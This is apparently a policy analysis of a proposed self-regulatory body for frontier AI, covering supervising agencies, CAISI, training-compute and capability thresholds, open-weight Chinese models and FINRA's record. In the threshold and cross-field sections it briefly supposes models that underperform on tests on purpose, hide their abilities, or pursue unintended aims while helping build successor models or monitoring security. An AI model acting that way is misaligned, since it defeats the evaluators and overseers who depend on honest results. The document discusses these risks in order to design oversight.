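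A **refusal that takes effect only after agency review** would also probably survive, and it is the only one of the three designs that could both block the model and satisfy most courts. The supervising agency would examine the test, hear the startup's objections and make its own decision. This meets *Adkins* and *Alpine*, and it provides the prior government approval that the Fifth Circuit found missing in horse racing regulation. The Washington Examiner commentary also called for the government to review serious sanctions before they took effect. The D.C. Circuit noted that an expulsion after full review would come from the SEC, whose members are properly appointed. It left open whether a hearing before an improperly appointed FINRA officer would still have to be repeated. Congress could reduce that risk by having an agency official hold the hearing.

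If the SEC delays FINRA's expulsion of a broker, the broker stays in business. But if the law forbids the release of any AI model without a certificate, delaying the SRO's refusal to certify a model would still leave the startup without one. The SRO could keep the model off the market by withholding approval, and the agency's review would in practice come too late. The statute should therefore let the startup release the model on a fixed date unless the agency has adopted the refusal.

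If Congress left this out, the government could defend the omission by pointing out that firms FINRA refuses to admit already stay out of the market while they appeal to the SEC, and that *Alpine* did not address those firms. That argument would still be a risky basis for a new statute.

A **refusal that took effect immediately** would probably fail. The Fifth Circuit would object that a private body had acted without the agency's approval. The D.C. Circuit would probably object too, because the startup could run out of money before the agency decided its appeal. The Sixth Circuit might uphold the statute in general if the agency could fully reconsider each refusal, but the startup could still argue that the law was unconstitutional in its own case. The foundation's appointments argument would also be strongest here, since the SRO's employees would be making a binding decision under federal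 law.

Some models may be too dangerous to leave available while the agency completes a full review. The SRO could send its findings to the agency, which could issue a temporary order itself and hold a hearing soon afterwards. Courts have long allowed the government to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908, for example, the Supreme Court held that Chicago health officials could seize and destroy poultry they considered rotten without first hearing from the owner.

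## Choosing the government agency that supervises

An AI SRO could probably block a model lawfully only if a federal agency first reviewed the case independently. The agency therefore needs expertise as well as legal authority. If its staff could not understand the evidence, they would have to trust the SRO or delay releases while they learned.

The supervisor would have at least five jobs:

- It would approve, reject or rewrite the SRO's rules, which takes people who can tell when a proposed test is too easy to pass.
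- It would review fines and refusals, often within weeks, because a blocked developer quickly loses ground to its rivals.
- It would hold classified results. Trump's June order calls for classified cyberattack tests, so the agency would need cleared staff and secure computers to check them.
- It would judge technical evidence. If a startup says a biology test is flawed, someone at the agency must be able to find out whether the startup is right.
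- It would discipline the SRO itself for failing to enforce its own rules.

Thomas adds that the supervisor should approve the SRO's budget, decide which companies have to join, and write the rules for open-weight models. No agency could do all of this in December 2026, because the legal experience and the scientists are in different agencies.

### How agencies supervise existing private regulators

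Congress has put private regulators under federal agencies in several industries. The table compares five of them.

| Private regulator and supervisor | Statute | Membership | Funding | Supervisor's power over rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA and the SEC | Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended | Compulsory for most brokers | Mostly fees from members | Approves most rules in advance and can rewrite any of them |
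| National Futures Association (NFA) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Commodity Exchange Act, as amended in 1974 | Compulsory for most firms that handle customers' futures trades | Dues and a small charge on trades | Can review new rules before they take effect, cancel existing ones, and amend some if the NFA refuses to |
| North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) | Federal Power Act, as amended in 2005 | Optional, but the standards bind every owner, operator and user of the main power grid | Charges that utilities pass on to their customers | Approves standards or sends them back; can order NERC to propose one but cannot write it |
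| Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority and the FTC | Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 | No members, but people and racetracks taking part in covered races must register | Fees on the racing industry, which state racing commissions can choose to collect | Approves rules and, since December 2022, can rewrite them |
| PCAOB and the SEC | Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | No members, but firms that audit public companies or brokers must register | Mostly fees on public companies and brokers | Approves rules and can rewrite them |

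Congress has put the CFTC, FERC and the FTC in charge of private regulators, as well as the SEC, so Kahn is wrong to claim that only the SEC has statutory power to oversee SROs. The SEC has the most experience, since it also supervises the stock exchanges and the clearing houses that settle trades. The PCAOB is an SRO only in a loose sense because the SEC appoints its members.

The Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC approve rules that require futures firms to join an association, so the agency could make membership compulsory without going back to Congress. Brokers, by contrast, could stay out of the NASD until Congress passed a new law in 1983. An AI statute with a clause like the one for futures would suit Hassabis's plan to begin with voluntary review, since the supervisor could make review mandatory once the tests worked.

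If the supervisor can't write rules itself, fixing a standard can take years, as it did for the electric grid. FERC approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid in January 2008 but ordered many changes, which it had to wait for NERC to write. It approved the version meant to complete those changes only in November 2013. A delay like that would make an AI standard useless, because several generations of models would have been released and replaced by then. Thomas would let the AI supervisor demand a rule by a deadline, as FERC can, and then write the rule itself if the SRO's submission was inadequate.

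### The SEC, Treasury, the FTC and Energy

The SEC's experience is the main argument for the Bessent plan as Bloomberg reported it. SEC staff know how to examine a rule filing, hear an appeal and inspect a private regulator. But another agency could hire people with those skills fairly quickly, whereas the SEC would need years to build secure laboratories and recruit weapons scientists. Until then, the SEC would have to ask CAISI or another agency what a test result meant, and that agency would often in practice make decisions that legally belonged to the SEC.

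The Treasury has political influence. The news site Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes Treasury Secretary Bessent and Wiles pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to the company's models. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Bessent also sits on that task force, which Trump announced in October to work on AI. The Treasury has some experience with supervision, since one of its bureaus examines national banks. Thomas objects that the department does no closely related technical work. Its influence in 2026 also depends a lot on Bessent and might not last after he leaves.

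The FTC supervises horse racing's private regulator and can already sue companies that deceive their customers, including about safety. It also enforces the antitrust laws, which would help it notice if developers were using safety meetings to divide up the market. Thomas rejects both the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission because of their "political baggage" and entrenched cultures. The FTC's lack of weapons scientists is a more concrete problem, because it would have to depend on other agencies for the most dangerous tests, as the SEC would.

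The Energy Department has the strongest scientific expertise of the candidate agencies. Its national laboratories employ experts on nuclear and biological threats who hold security clearances, and they run some of the world's fastest computers. Hawley's bill would have the department test advanced AI, and Transformer reported that some House members had discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State department.

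Thomas objects that Energy lacks a regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy. The second point seems weak, because much of the department's work concerns nuclear weapons. The first is more serious. FERC is formally part of the department but makes its decisions independently, so its experience with NERC gives the secretary's own staff no practice in supervising a private regulator. Energy also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and might not want to punish its partners.

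A **new agency** could hire for all five jobs from the start. Thomas proposed one in April, but by July he considered it the hardest option to get through Congress and thought it could take years to set up. He also rejects a committee of agencies, citing the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of the main financial regulators that he calls cumbersome. A committee could share information about a model, but it would be poorly suited to deciding urgent appeals if its members had to agree first.

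### Commerce and CAISI

Commerce's advantage is that CAISI already tests frontier models. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then see what a model can do, as well as what it refuses to do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through a task force that CAISI convenes.

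#### Money and staff

CAISI has a very small budget for this work. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and it also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to spend over two years. Its budget was therefore about $15 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027.

IFP estimated that CAISI needed $26 million a year for a limited version of the tasks the administration had given it, and $84 million for all of them. Neither figure includes the cost of supervising an SRO, which would also require lawyers, hearing officers and inspectors. IFP argues for a larger CAISI, but its assumptions are fairly modest. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, well below what leading AI companies pay. Even at that rate, the $15 million would cover about 43 people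 and leave nothing for computers.

CAISI does not appear to publish its headcount, but by Transformer's count, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than three times as many staff and almost six times the funding. Transformer also noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their newest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That may understate CAISI's work, some of which is classified, but it is not encouraging for an agency that would have to check other people's tests.

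Congress has considered doing more for CAISI. The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million for it. A narrower House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's duties into law but authorize only $20 million, because House rules prevented its supporters from seeking more.

OpenAI wants CAISI to have a permanent legal basis, faster hiring, classified computers and a director who reports to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI, once it has the capacity, evaluate the most capable models before release but have no power to block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the evaluation requirement would bind developers only to the extent that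 CAISI could keep up with their releases.

An AI SRO could have the same problem if its statute let a developer release a model the SRO had refused unless the supervisor upheld the refusal by a fixed date. A supervisor with 43 people could easily miss that date, and a model that had failed its tests would go on sale. Congress would have to provide the staff before the deadline took effect.

#### Leadership and independence

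CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reported that Fall gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman then took over as acting head. Raman is the director of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

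CAISI also had little influence on the year's biggest decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on officials' decisions. Transformer also reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The halt may not have been immediate or complete, since NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

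By October, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

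In early November CAISI still had no permanent director. Its leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring CAISI more money. No further change appears to have become public by December 6.

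#### Whether Commerce is still the best choice

In July, before the October plan became public, Thomas proposed a new supervisor within Commerce, built around CAISI's model testing and its coordination with other agencies. Those functions would move out of NIST, which sets technical standards and does not regulate. CAISI's work on standards, foreign models and international cooperation would stay at NIST. Thomas accepts that Commerce tends to favor industry, but thinks any supervisor will now follow the politics of the party in power.

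The plan does not address a conflict of interest in appeals. If CAISI's testers designed a classified biology test for the SRO and a developer appealed the result, CAISI, as supervisor, would be judging its own test. Congress could give such appeals to a separate office with its own technical staff, or have a national laboratory repeat the test.

Commerce is still probably the best choice, provided that Congress gives its staff a legal right to use Energy's laboratories and secure computers. It has working relationships with the developers and staff who already test their models. But if CAISI's senior staff moved to the White House and others left, Commerce would have little more to build on than the Treasury has, and Energy would become the better choice.

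### If the president can dismiss the supervisor

*Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the head of almost any agency, so Thomas concludes that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency to another. He would choose the supervising agency for its expertise and rely on the SRO's nonprofit board for independence, since only the board could remove its members.

Gadinis is more pessimistic. He writes that a new cabinet department, an office that can block models and a FINRA for AI would all ultimately answer to an official whom the president can fire at will. He would therefore rely on a private standards board and outside auditors instead of an agency. He also doubts that a formal structure is enough to keep a private body independent, citing OpenAI, whose nonprofit board was supposed to check the chief executive but collapsed when it tried.

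The events at CAISI support Gadinis's concern about political control, but they do not show that every agency will fail. Presidents could dismiss the heads of many safety regulators long before *Slaughter*, including the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a president who cares about one of them has a much stronger reason to interfere in a single decision than in a routine crash test.

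Thomas's answer also has limits, because the Constitution requires the supervisor to keep final authority over the SRO. Suppose the SRO's testers find that a model gives dangerous help with a virus, and the president is close to the company that made the model. The board can refuse to change the finding, and nobody in the White House can fire its members. But the president can tell the supervisor to overrule the board, and replace the supervisor's head if he or she refuses. The supervisor could also pressure the board more quietly by rejecting its budget.

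The board would still make interference harder to hide. The supervisor would have to overrule a written finding and give reasons that a court could review, whereas officials can shelve a government tester's report without telling anyone. This protection works only if the SRO has the right to publish at least a summary of its findings, including those based on classified tests. Otherwise, the supervisor could overrule even an independent board in every important dispute without the public knowing.

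A president could also use the supervisor against a disfavored company, by having it demand rules that only that company would find hard to meet. Thomas would require the supervisor to consult the public before making such demands, to justify them, and to face judicial review. These requirements would not stop a determined president, but they would give the company time and evidence for a lawsuit, which Anthropic lacked when it received its export-control order in June.

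### Several regulators instead of one

Frazier would divide supervision among several agencies. He proposes a group of specialized private bodies, each under an agency that already works on the risk in question. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for example, and a biology body to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would keep all the agencies informed about new models, decide which models counted as frontier models, and set a minimum level of testing for all the bodies.

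He expects these agencies to know their fields well enough to notice when a private body does poor work. The bodies could audit one another, and public scores would show which were too strict or too lenient. A company whose model is built only to design proteins could go to the biology body and not have to follow rules on hacking. No single body would gain enough power to prompt the steady federal takeover that Frazier sees in FINRA's history.

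The design is less convincing for general-purpose models, which most frontier developers build. Suppose a new model can break into hospital networks and help someone make a dangerous virus. Both bodies would have a claim to test it. If approval from either were enough, the developer would go to the more lenient one. Frazier warns about such forum shopping and thinks a common federal minimum would help, but a minimum would not settle which body makes the final decision.

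Requiring approval from both the cybersecurity body and the biology body would prevent the developer from choosing between them, but the two might make incompatible demands. The cybersecurity body might want security firms to have an early version with few safeguards, like Mythos 5, to find and fix weaknesses in hospital software. The biology body might refuse to let anyone outside the company have a version without safeguards against helping to make viruses. Both positions would be sensible within their own fields, and Frazier gives no rule for resolving such a conflict. The developer might also have to appeal to two agencies with different procedures.

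Some dangers would also involve both bodies' fields, and both might miss them. A model might hack into a DNA supplier's ordering system to bypass its checks on who can buy dangerous sequences. The cybersecurity testers might treat this as an ordinary break-in, while the biology testers might never give the model a computer network to attack. Deception raises a similar problem, since neither CISA nor the health department is an obvious judge of whether a model is hiding its abilities. Frazier would leave CAISI only a small class of questions that cut across fields, but that class could be quite large for general-purpose models.

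The agencies also may not be ready. IFP found that CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, although the model's main danger was in CISA's own field. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories, so several agencies would examine the same few companies and compete for the same small group of experts.

Congress could keep the useful part of Frazier's plan by having specialists run the tests and a single agency decide on the release. Each group of specialists would send its findings to that agency by the same date, and the agency would resolve any conflicts between the safeguards they recommend. Frazier already wants a federal agency to make or review any decision that keeps a model off the market. For a general-purpose model, the statute would have to name a single agency to do this.

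## Deciding which developers and models are covered

After naming a supervising agency, Congress must decide which companies have to join the AI SRO and which models need review. The 2026 proposals use thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, the model's test scores, and the size of its developer. Each would exempt some dangerous models or cover some harmless ones. Open-weight models from abroad are a harder problem, because a developer in Beijing can ignore an American membership rule.

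### Computing power used in training

Google and Thomas would both start with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The total used to train a model is roughly 6 times its number of parameters times the number of tokens in its training data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

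Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 45 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) = 1.08 × 10^26

This model is just over the threshold. If the developer stopped at 41 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.8 × 10^25 and the model would be exempt, although it would be almost as capable. The advantage of the rule is that a developer can do this calculation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

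Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward training compute. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the 10^26 threshold. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for K2's successor, 104 billion of them active. K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, roughly ten times K2's data, so its initial training probably fell short. Yet K3 scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

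A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 operations of training compute was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, when most of them will be well behind the frontier.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The formula describes initial training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, cited estimates that this later training took 10 to 20 percent of the total and would probably grow (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). In March 2026, Lee Robinson of Cursor, a coding platform, wrote that only about a quarter of the computing power used to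 train its model went into the Kimi model it started from, and the rest went into Cursor's own training, according to Digital Applied (2026).

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, shows how much later training can matter. It has the same base as K3, and the main difference is that it had far more reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A regulator that counted only initial training would count the same amount of training for both models.

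Counting all the training would help, but Congress would have to decide what to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs, or the computing power that an older model used to write training data for a new one. The total would also have to combine training done by different companies. If one company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train an open-weight model and another uses 4 × 10^25 to improve it, the finished model exceeds the threshold even though neither company does alone.

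When a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation, a count of the new model's training operations leaves out those used to train the stronger model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate millions of conversations with Claude for this purpose (Miraflow, 2026). Better design also lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Moonshot AI put K3's efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026). If so, 4 × 10^25 operations can now achieve what used to take 10^26.

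A model can also do better after training if it has more time for each question. OpenAI's o1 showed this in 2024, and within months the much smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding. Moonshot AI planned low, high and maximum settings for how long K3 thinks, none of which changes the total compute used to train it.

### Scores on capability tests

Google accepts much of this criticism. It wants to replace the 10^26 threshold with a test of whether a model can seriously help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hassabis would use benchmark scores from the start. Either test would cover a small, cheap model that turned out to be dangerous.

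But the result depends on which test the regulator uses. K3 was near the frontier on popular benchmarks but far behind it on a British institute's cyberattack test, according to The Decoder. The threshold matters just as much. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the exploit tasks. If the threshold on that test were 85 percent, the regulator would cover this unreleased version and exempt the one Moonshot released.

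A threshold based on test scores also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive "perverse", since the public still relies on developers for most of what it knows about these models. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests that determine coverage.

Hassabis's plan to update the thresholds as models improve could also remove dangerous models from the frontier class. Suppose a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Two years later, every leading model is far more capable, so the body raises the threshold and the old model no longer counts as frontier. It is still as dangerous as before, unless defenses have improved. Tests for dangerous skills therefore need a fixed standard, even if the definition of the frontier changes.

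### Revenue and research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies rather than models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks, whose own decisions can make a safe product risky overnight. An AI developer can similarly create danger through weak security, careless hiring or the way it combines several models. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so the government can approve it once.

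Spending is also easier for legislators to follow than training methods. Spending totals also include experiments and failed runs, which are important to count because Epoch AI found that final training runs use only a minority of developers' research computing power. A company might try to split its budget among subsidiaries to avoid coverage, but banking and labor law already have ways of treating connected companies as one.

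In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering a developer only if it built models using more than 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out the same rule. The computing threshold is a tenth of Google's, so startups would be exempt mainly because of the financial test.

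This financial threshold would exempt small companies, including those with dangerous models. A startup that spent $200 million distilling a frontier model would be exempt whatever its model could do. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have a very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many companies behind the frontier. Financial thresholds are also hard to apply abroad. Epoch AI had to work from figures that covered only part of 2025 even for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that have disclosed their finances.

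Congress could use the three measures for different purposes, starting with research spending to decide which companies must join the SRO. It could require any other developer that trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, counting all training, to run a short set of tests, and a model with a high score would get a full review. Because compute would trigger the duty to test, developers would lose most of their incentive to avoid finding out what their models can do. A distilled model trained with little compute could still escape these rules, so the agency would also need the power to designate individual models as covered.

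### Who should set the threshold

Thomas would give control of the threshold to the supervising agency, with the SRO only advising. Membership determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so existing members would have reason to set the threshold low enough to burden a startup, or to choose a test on which an open-weight competitor scores high and their own models do not. But Hassabis would let the Standards Body choose and update the benchmarks, and Google would let the FARO write its own membership test, so both proposals need changing on this point.

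The agency would have to act fairly quickly. Anthropic suggests a review at least once a year, but Moonshot went from K3 to K3.1 Pro in about three months. Thomas would let the agency designate a company individually if it was plainly structured to evade the rules. This power is useful but could be abused politically, so the statute should require written reasons and allow an appeal.

The government's existing threshold is secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported in August that the administration had decided not to publish the framework it built under the June order. Much of the industry therefore did not know which models the framework covered or what scores mattered, and smaller laboratories objected. There is a good reason to keep the questions in a cyberattack test secret, since developers could train their models to pass it. That reason does not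 apply to spending or computing thresholds, which a startup needs to know before it raises money.

### Models used only inside the developer

Hassabis and Google would tie review to a model's release, which would leave out models that a developer keeps for its own staff. Such a model could still cause harm if someone stole it or if the developer used it to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a case in which a model with aims its developer did not intend helps build later models or monitors the company's security. Reviewing only releases would also give a company a reason to keep its most dangerous model in-house.

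Thomas would require internal models to pass safety tests before their developers could use them. Anthropic proposes a much weaker requirement, that developers publish a risk report at least every six months covering any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell. A developer could then use a model for months before outsiders learned what it could do.

Thomas's rule is stronger but hard to apply, because a model has no obvious first day of internal use. Researchers try out unfinished versions throughout training, and fully testing each one would nearly stop their work. Congress could instead require a test before a developer first lets a model change the company's software or run experiments without a person approving each step. The regulator would need inspections and whistleblower protections to enforce this, since customers would never see the model.

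### Foreign and open-weight models

The Hassabis plan would cover models regardless of their origin or openness. This is sensible, because a model that helps with a cyberattack is equally dangerous wherever its developer works. But Hassabis does not explain how the body would make a foreign developer submit its model.

Thomas would apply the rules to foreign developers without giving them a vote, and enforce the rules mainly through American businesses. For a closed foreign model, Congress would prohibit cloud companies, resellers and deployers (businesses that use a model in their own products or operations) from providing access until the SRO had certified the US version. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still reach the model through a foreign website, because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

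Open-weight models need a different procedure, since their developers may have no reason to take part and anyone can host a copy. The supervising agency would keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed publicly funded tests. If a model failed, a company that wanted to use it could propose a fix and pay for another test. Businesses could deploy an open-weight model only if it was on the registry. They would also have to attest, under penalty, that they had not retrained it to weaken safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

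Read literally, this would require a government test for every small open-weight model in the country. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a small model that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a farmer's phone. The registry should cover only open-weight models above the threshold that applies to closed models. The attestation is also weaker than it looks, because retraining a model for a harmless purpose can accidentally damage its safeguards.

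In the long run, Google wants countries to recognize one another's approvals, so that a model verified by the FARO would automatically count as verified elsewhere. Thomas would have each country test its own companies' models. Mutual recognition would save developers from repeating tests. But Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, fears that other countries would have to accept a standard shaped partly by American companies. The United States would also have to trust foreign tests. It might trust Britain's, but Congress is very unlikely to accept a Chinese certificate for a Chinese model.

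#### The rules applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own services on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. On December 3, the model was 93 days behind the closed frontier by the measure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The table shows how each threshold would probably apply to the model.

| Proposal | Threshold | Who sets or reviews it | Is K3.1 Pro covered? |
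|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10^26 operations, then a capability test | NIST or the FARO | Probably not at first, unless later training counts and was very large |
| Thomas | 10^26 operations, plus individual designation | Supervising agency | The same, unless the agency designates it |
| Hassabis | Benchmark scores | Standards Body | Probably, if the benchmarks include coding |
| Anthropic | 10^25 operations and a financial test | Government agency | Probably passes 10^25, which takes only about 16 trillion tokens; the rest depends on Moonshot's finances |
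| Ball and Ramakrishnan | More than $1 billion a year on research | Legislators or a regulator | Depends on Moonshot's spending |

Even if the model were covered, an order addressed to Moonshot might change little in the United States. On November 20, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported that American businesses already used Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use was hard to track. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American infrastructure, and one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.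 A company using K3.1 Pro in this way would have no dealings with Moonshot that a regulator could cut off.

Thomas's rules would reach such a company. From October 23, they would have barred American resellers from offering K3.1 Pro without a certificate. From November 4, businesses would have had to wait for the agency to register the model before running the weights themselves. A bank would probably comply, but a criminal would ignore the registry and download the weights, and could try to retrain the model on the hacking material that Moonshot had removed. Constantin points out that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

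Open-weight models limit what an AI SRO can achieve against misuse. If it keeps a dangerous American model off the market, a comparable open-weight model may be available in three or four months. Mozilla put the usual gap at about four months. The delay could still be valuable if software companies used it to repair the flaws that the American model had found. The registry would also protect businesses and their customers from models with weak safeguards, though this is a smaller benefit than keeping the models out of criminals' hands.

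### The market-entry objection

Critics can argue that this coverage would protect the largest American laboratories from competition, because startups would have to pay for tests and lawyers before earning anything from their models. Thomas replies that these costs are tiny compared with the cost of computing power at the frontier, and that startups building frontier models should be members so that someone represents their interests. His reply works for a company that trains a frontier model from scratch, but it is much weaker for one that cheaply improves an open-weight model, as Cursor did. A high spending threshold would exempt many such companies from membership, and the agency could pay for their first tests as it would for models on the registry.

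The registry could harm competition more than the membership rules would. By Mozilla's count, the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60 percent as much. The House chairmen concluded that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete with China's on price and performance. If the agency refused to register the Chinese models, or took a year to test them, many American businesses would have to buy from the closed laboratories that had called for the regulator.

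The politics make this a real danger. *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China's press release for the chairmen's report, accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. According to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the report itself warns that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions, as happened with Huawei's telephone equipment. The report recommends barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

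The best protection would be to give American and Chinese models the same tests and pass marks, with a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal for any business that wants to use the model. Some of the chairmen's concerns, such as dependence on a foreign supplier, are unrelated to how dangerous a model is. Congress can address them in a separate law, as it did with Huawei, or help American open-weight developers compete. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the agency used safety tests to keep Chinese models out for reasons other than safety, it would lose credibility with the countries that Google hopes will exchange approvals with the United States.

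Equal treatment might also make Chinese models safer. Moonshot lowered its model's score on its own exploit test by almost ten points without any American rule requiring it, although Thomas assumes that open-weight developers have no incentive to comply. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company made the cuts as fears of AI-driven hacking grew. A developer that wanted American business customers would have a stronger reason to make such cuts if they could get its model onto the registry. Refusing every Chinese model would remove that incentive.

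## Board, funding and staff: keeping the regulator independent of its members

The companies that would pay for an AI SRO could also profit from its decisions. A registry that kept out cheap Chinese models, or a test that a rival's model failed, could be worth far more to a leading laboratory than its annual fee. FINRA has always depended on its members' money, and its record gives some reason to worry that it is too lenient with them. But nobody seems to have shown that industry funding causes the leniency.

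### FINRA's record

The broadest evidence concerns brokers rather than FINRA itself. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used a database of every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. It found that 7 percent had a record of misconduct, rising to more than 15 percent at some of the largest firms. About a third of the offenders had offended more than once. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but an early draft of the paper found that 44 percent of those were working in the industry again within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

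FINRA can bar people from the industry, so it could have kept many of these advisers out. But the study tracked advisers and their employers rather than FINRA's decisions, and it did not compare FINRA with a government-run regulator of the same industry. A settled customer complaint could also put an adviser in the misconduct group, though it would not always justify a bar.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has examined how the SEC supervises FINRA. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2021) analyzed documents from 69 reviews of FINRA that the SEC carried out in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, or nearly two a month, so the SEC can tell its critics that it checks on FINRA regularly. The reviews covered subjects that Congress had listed in a 2010 law, including governance and funding, and typically focused on FINRA's procedures and how it carried them out. But FINRA could follow all its procedures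 and still punish too few brokers. GAO also thought the SEC could do more to meet its own goals for overseeing FINRA. In its 2026 letter to the SEC, GAO gave priority to a recommendation about blockchain, which suggests that it did not consider FINRA the SEC's most urgent problem.

#### The "restricted" label

FINRA's handling of high-risk firms is more direct evidence. In 2017 Reuters identified 48 problem firms that employed 4,600 brokers (Greenberg 2017). A FINRA executive replied that "those are not new names to us" and that a special unit already monitored high-risk firms. The executive would not explain why FINRA did not name them publicly. In 2021 the SEC approved Rule 4111, which lets FINRA label a firm "restricted" and make it lock up money in a separate account. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* argues that the cost of the deposit is likely to change such firms' behavior.

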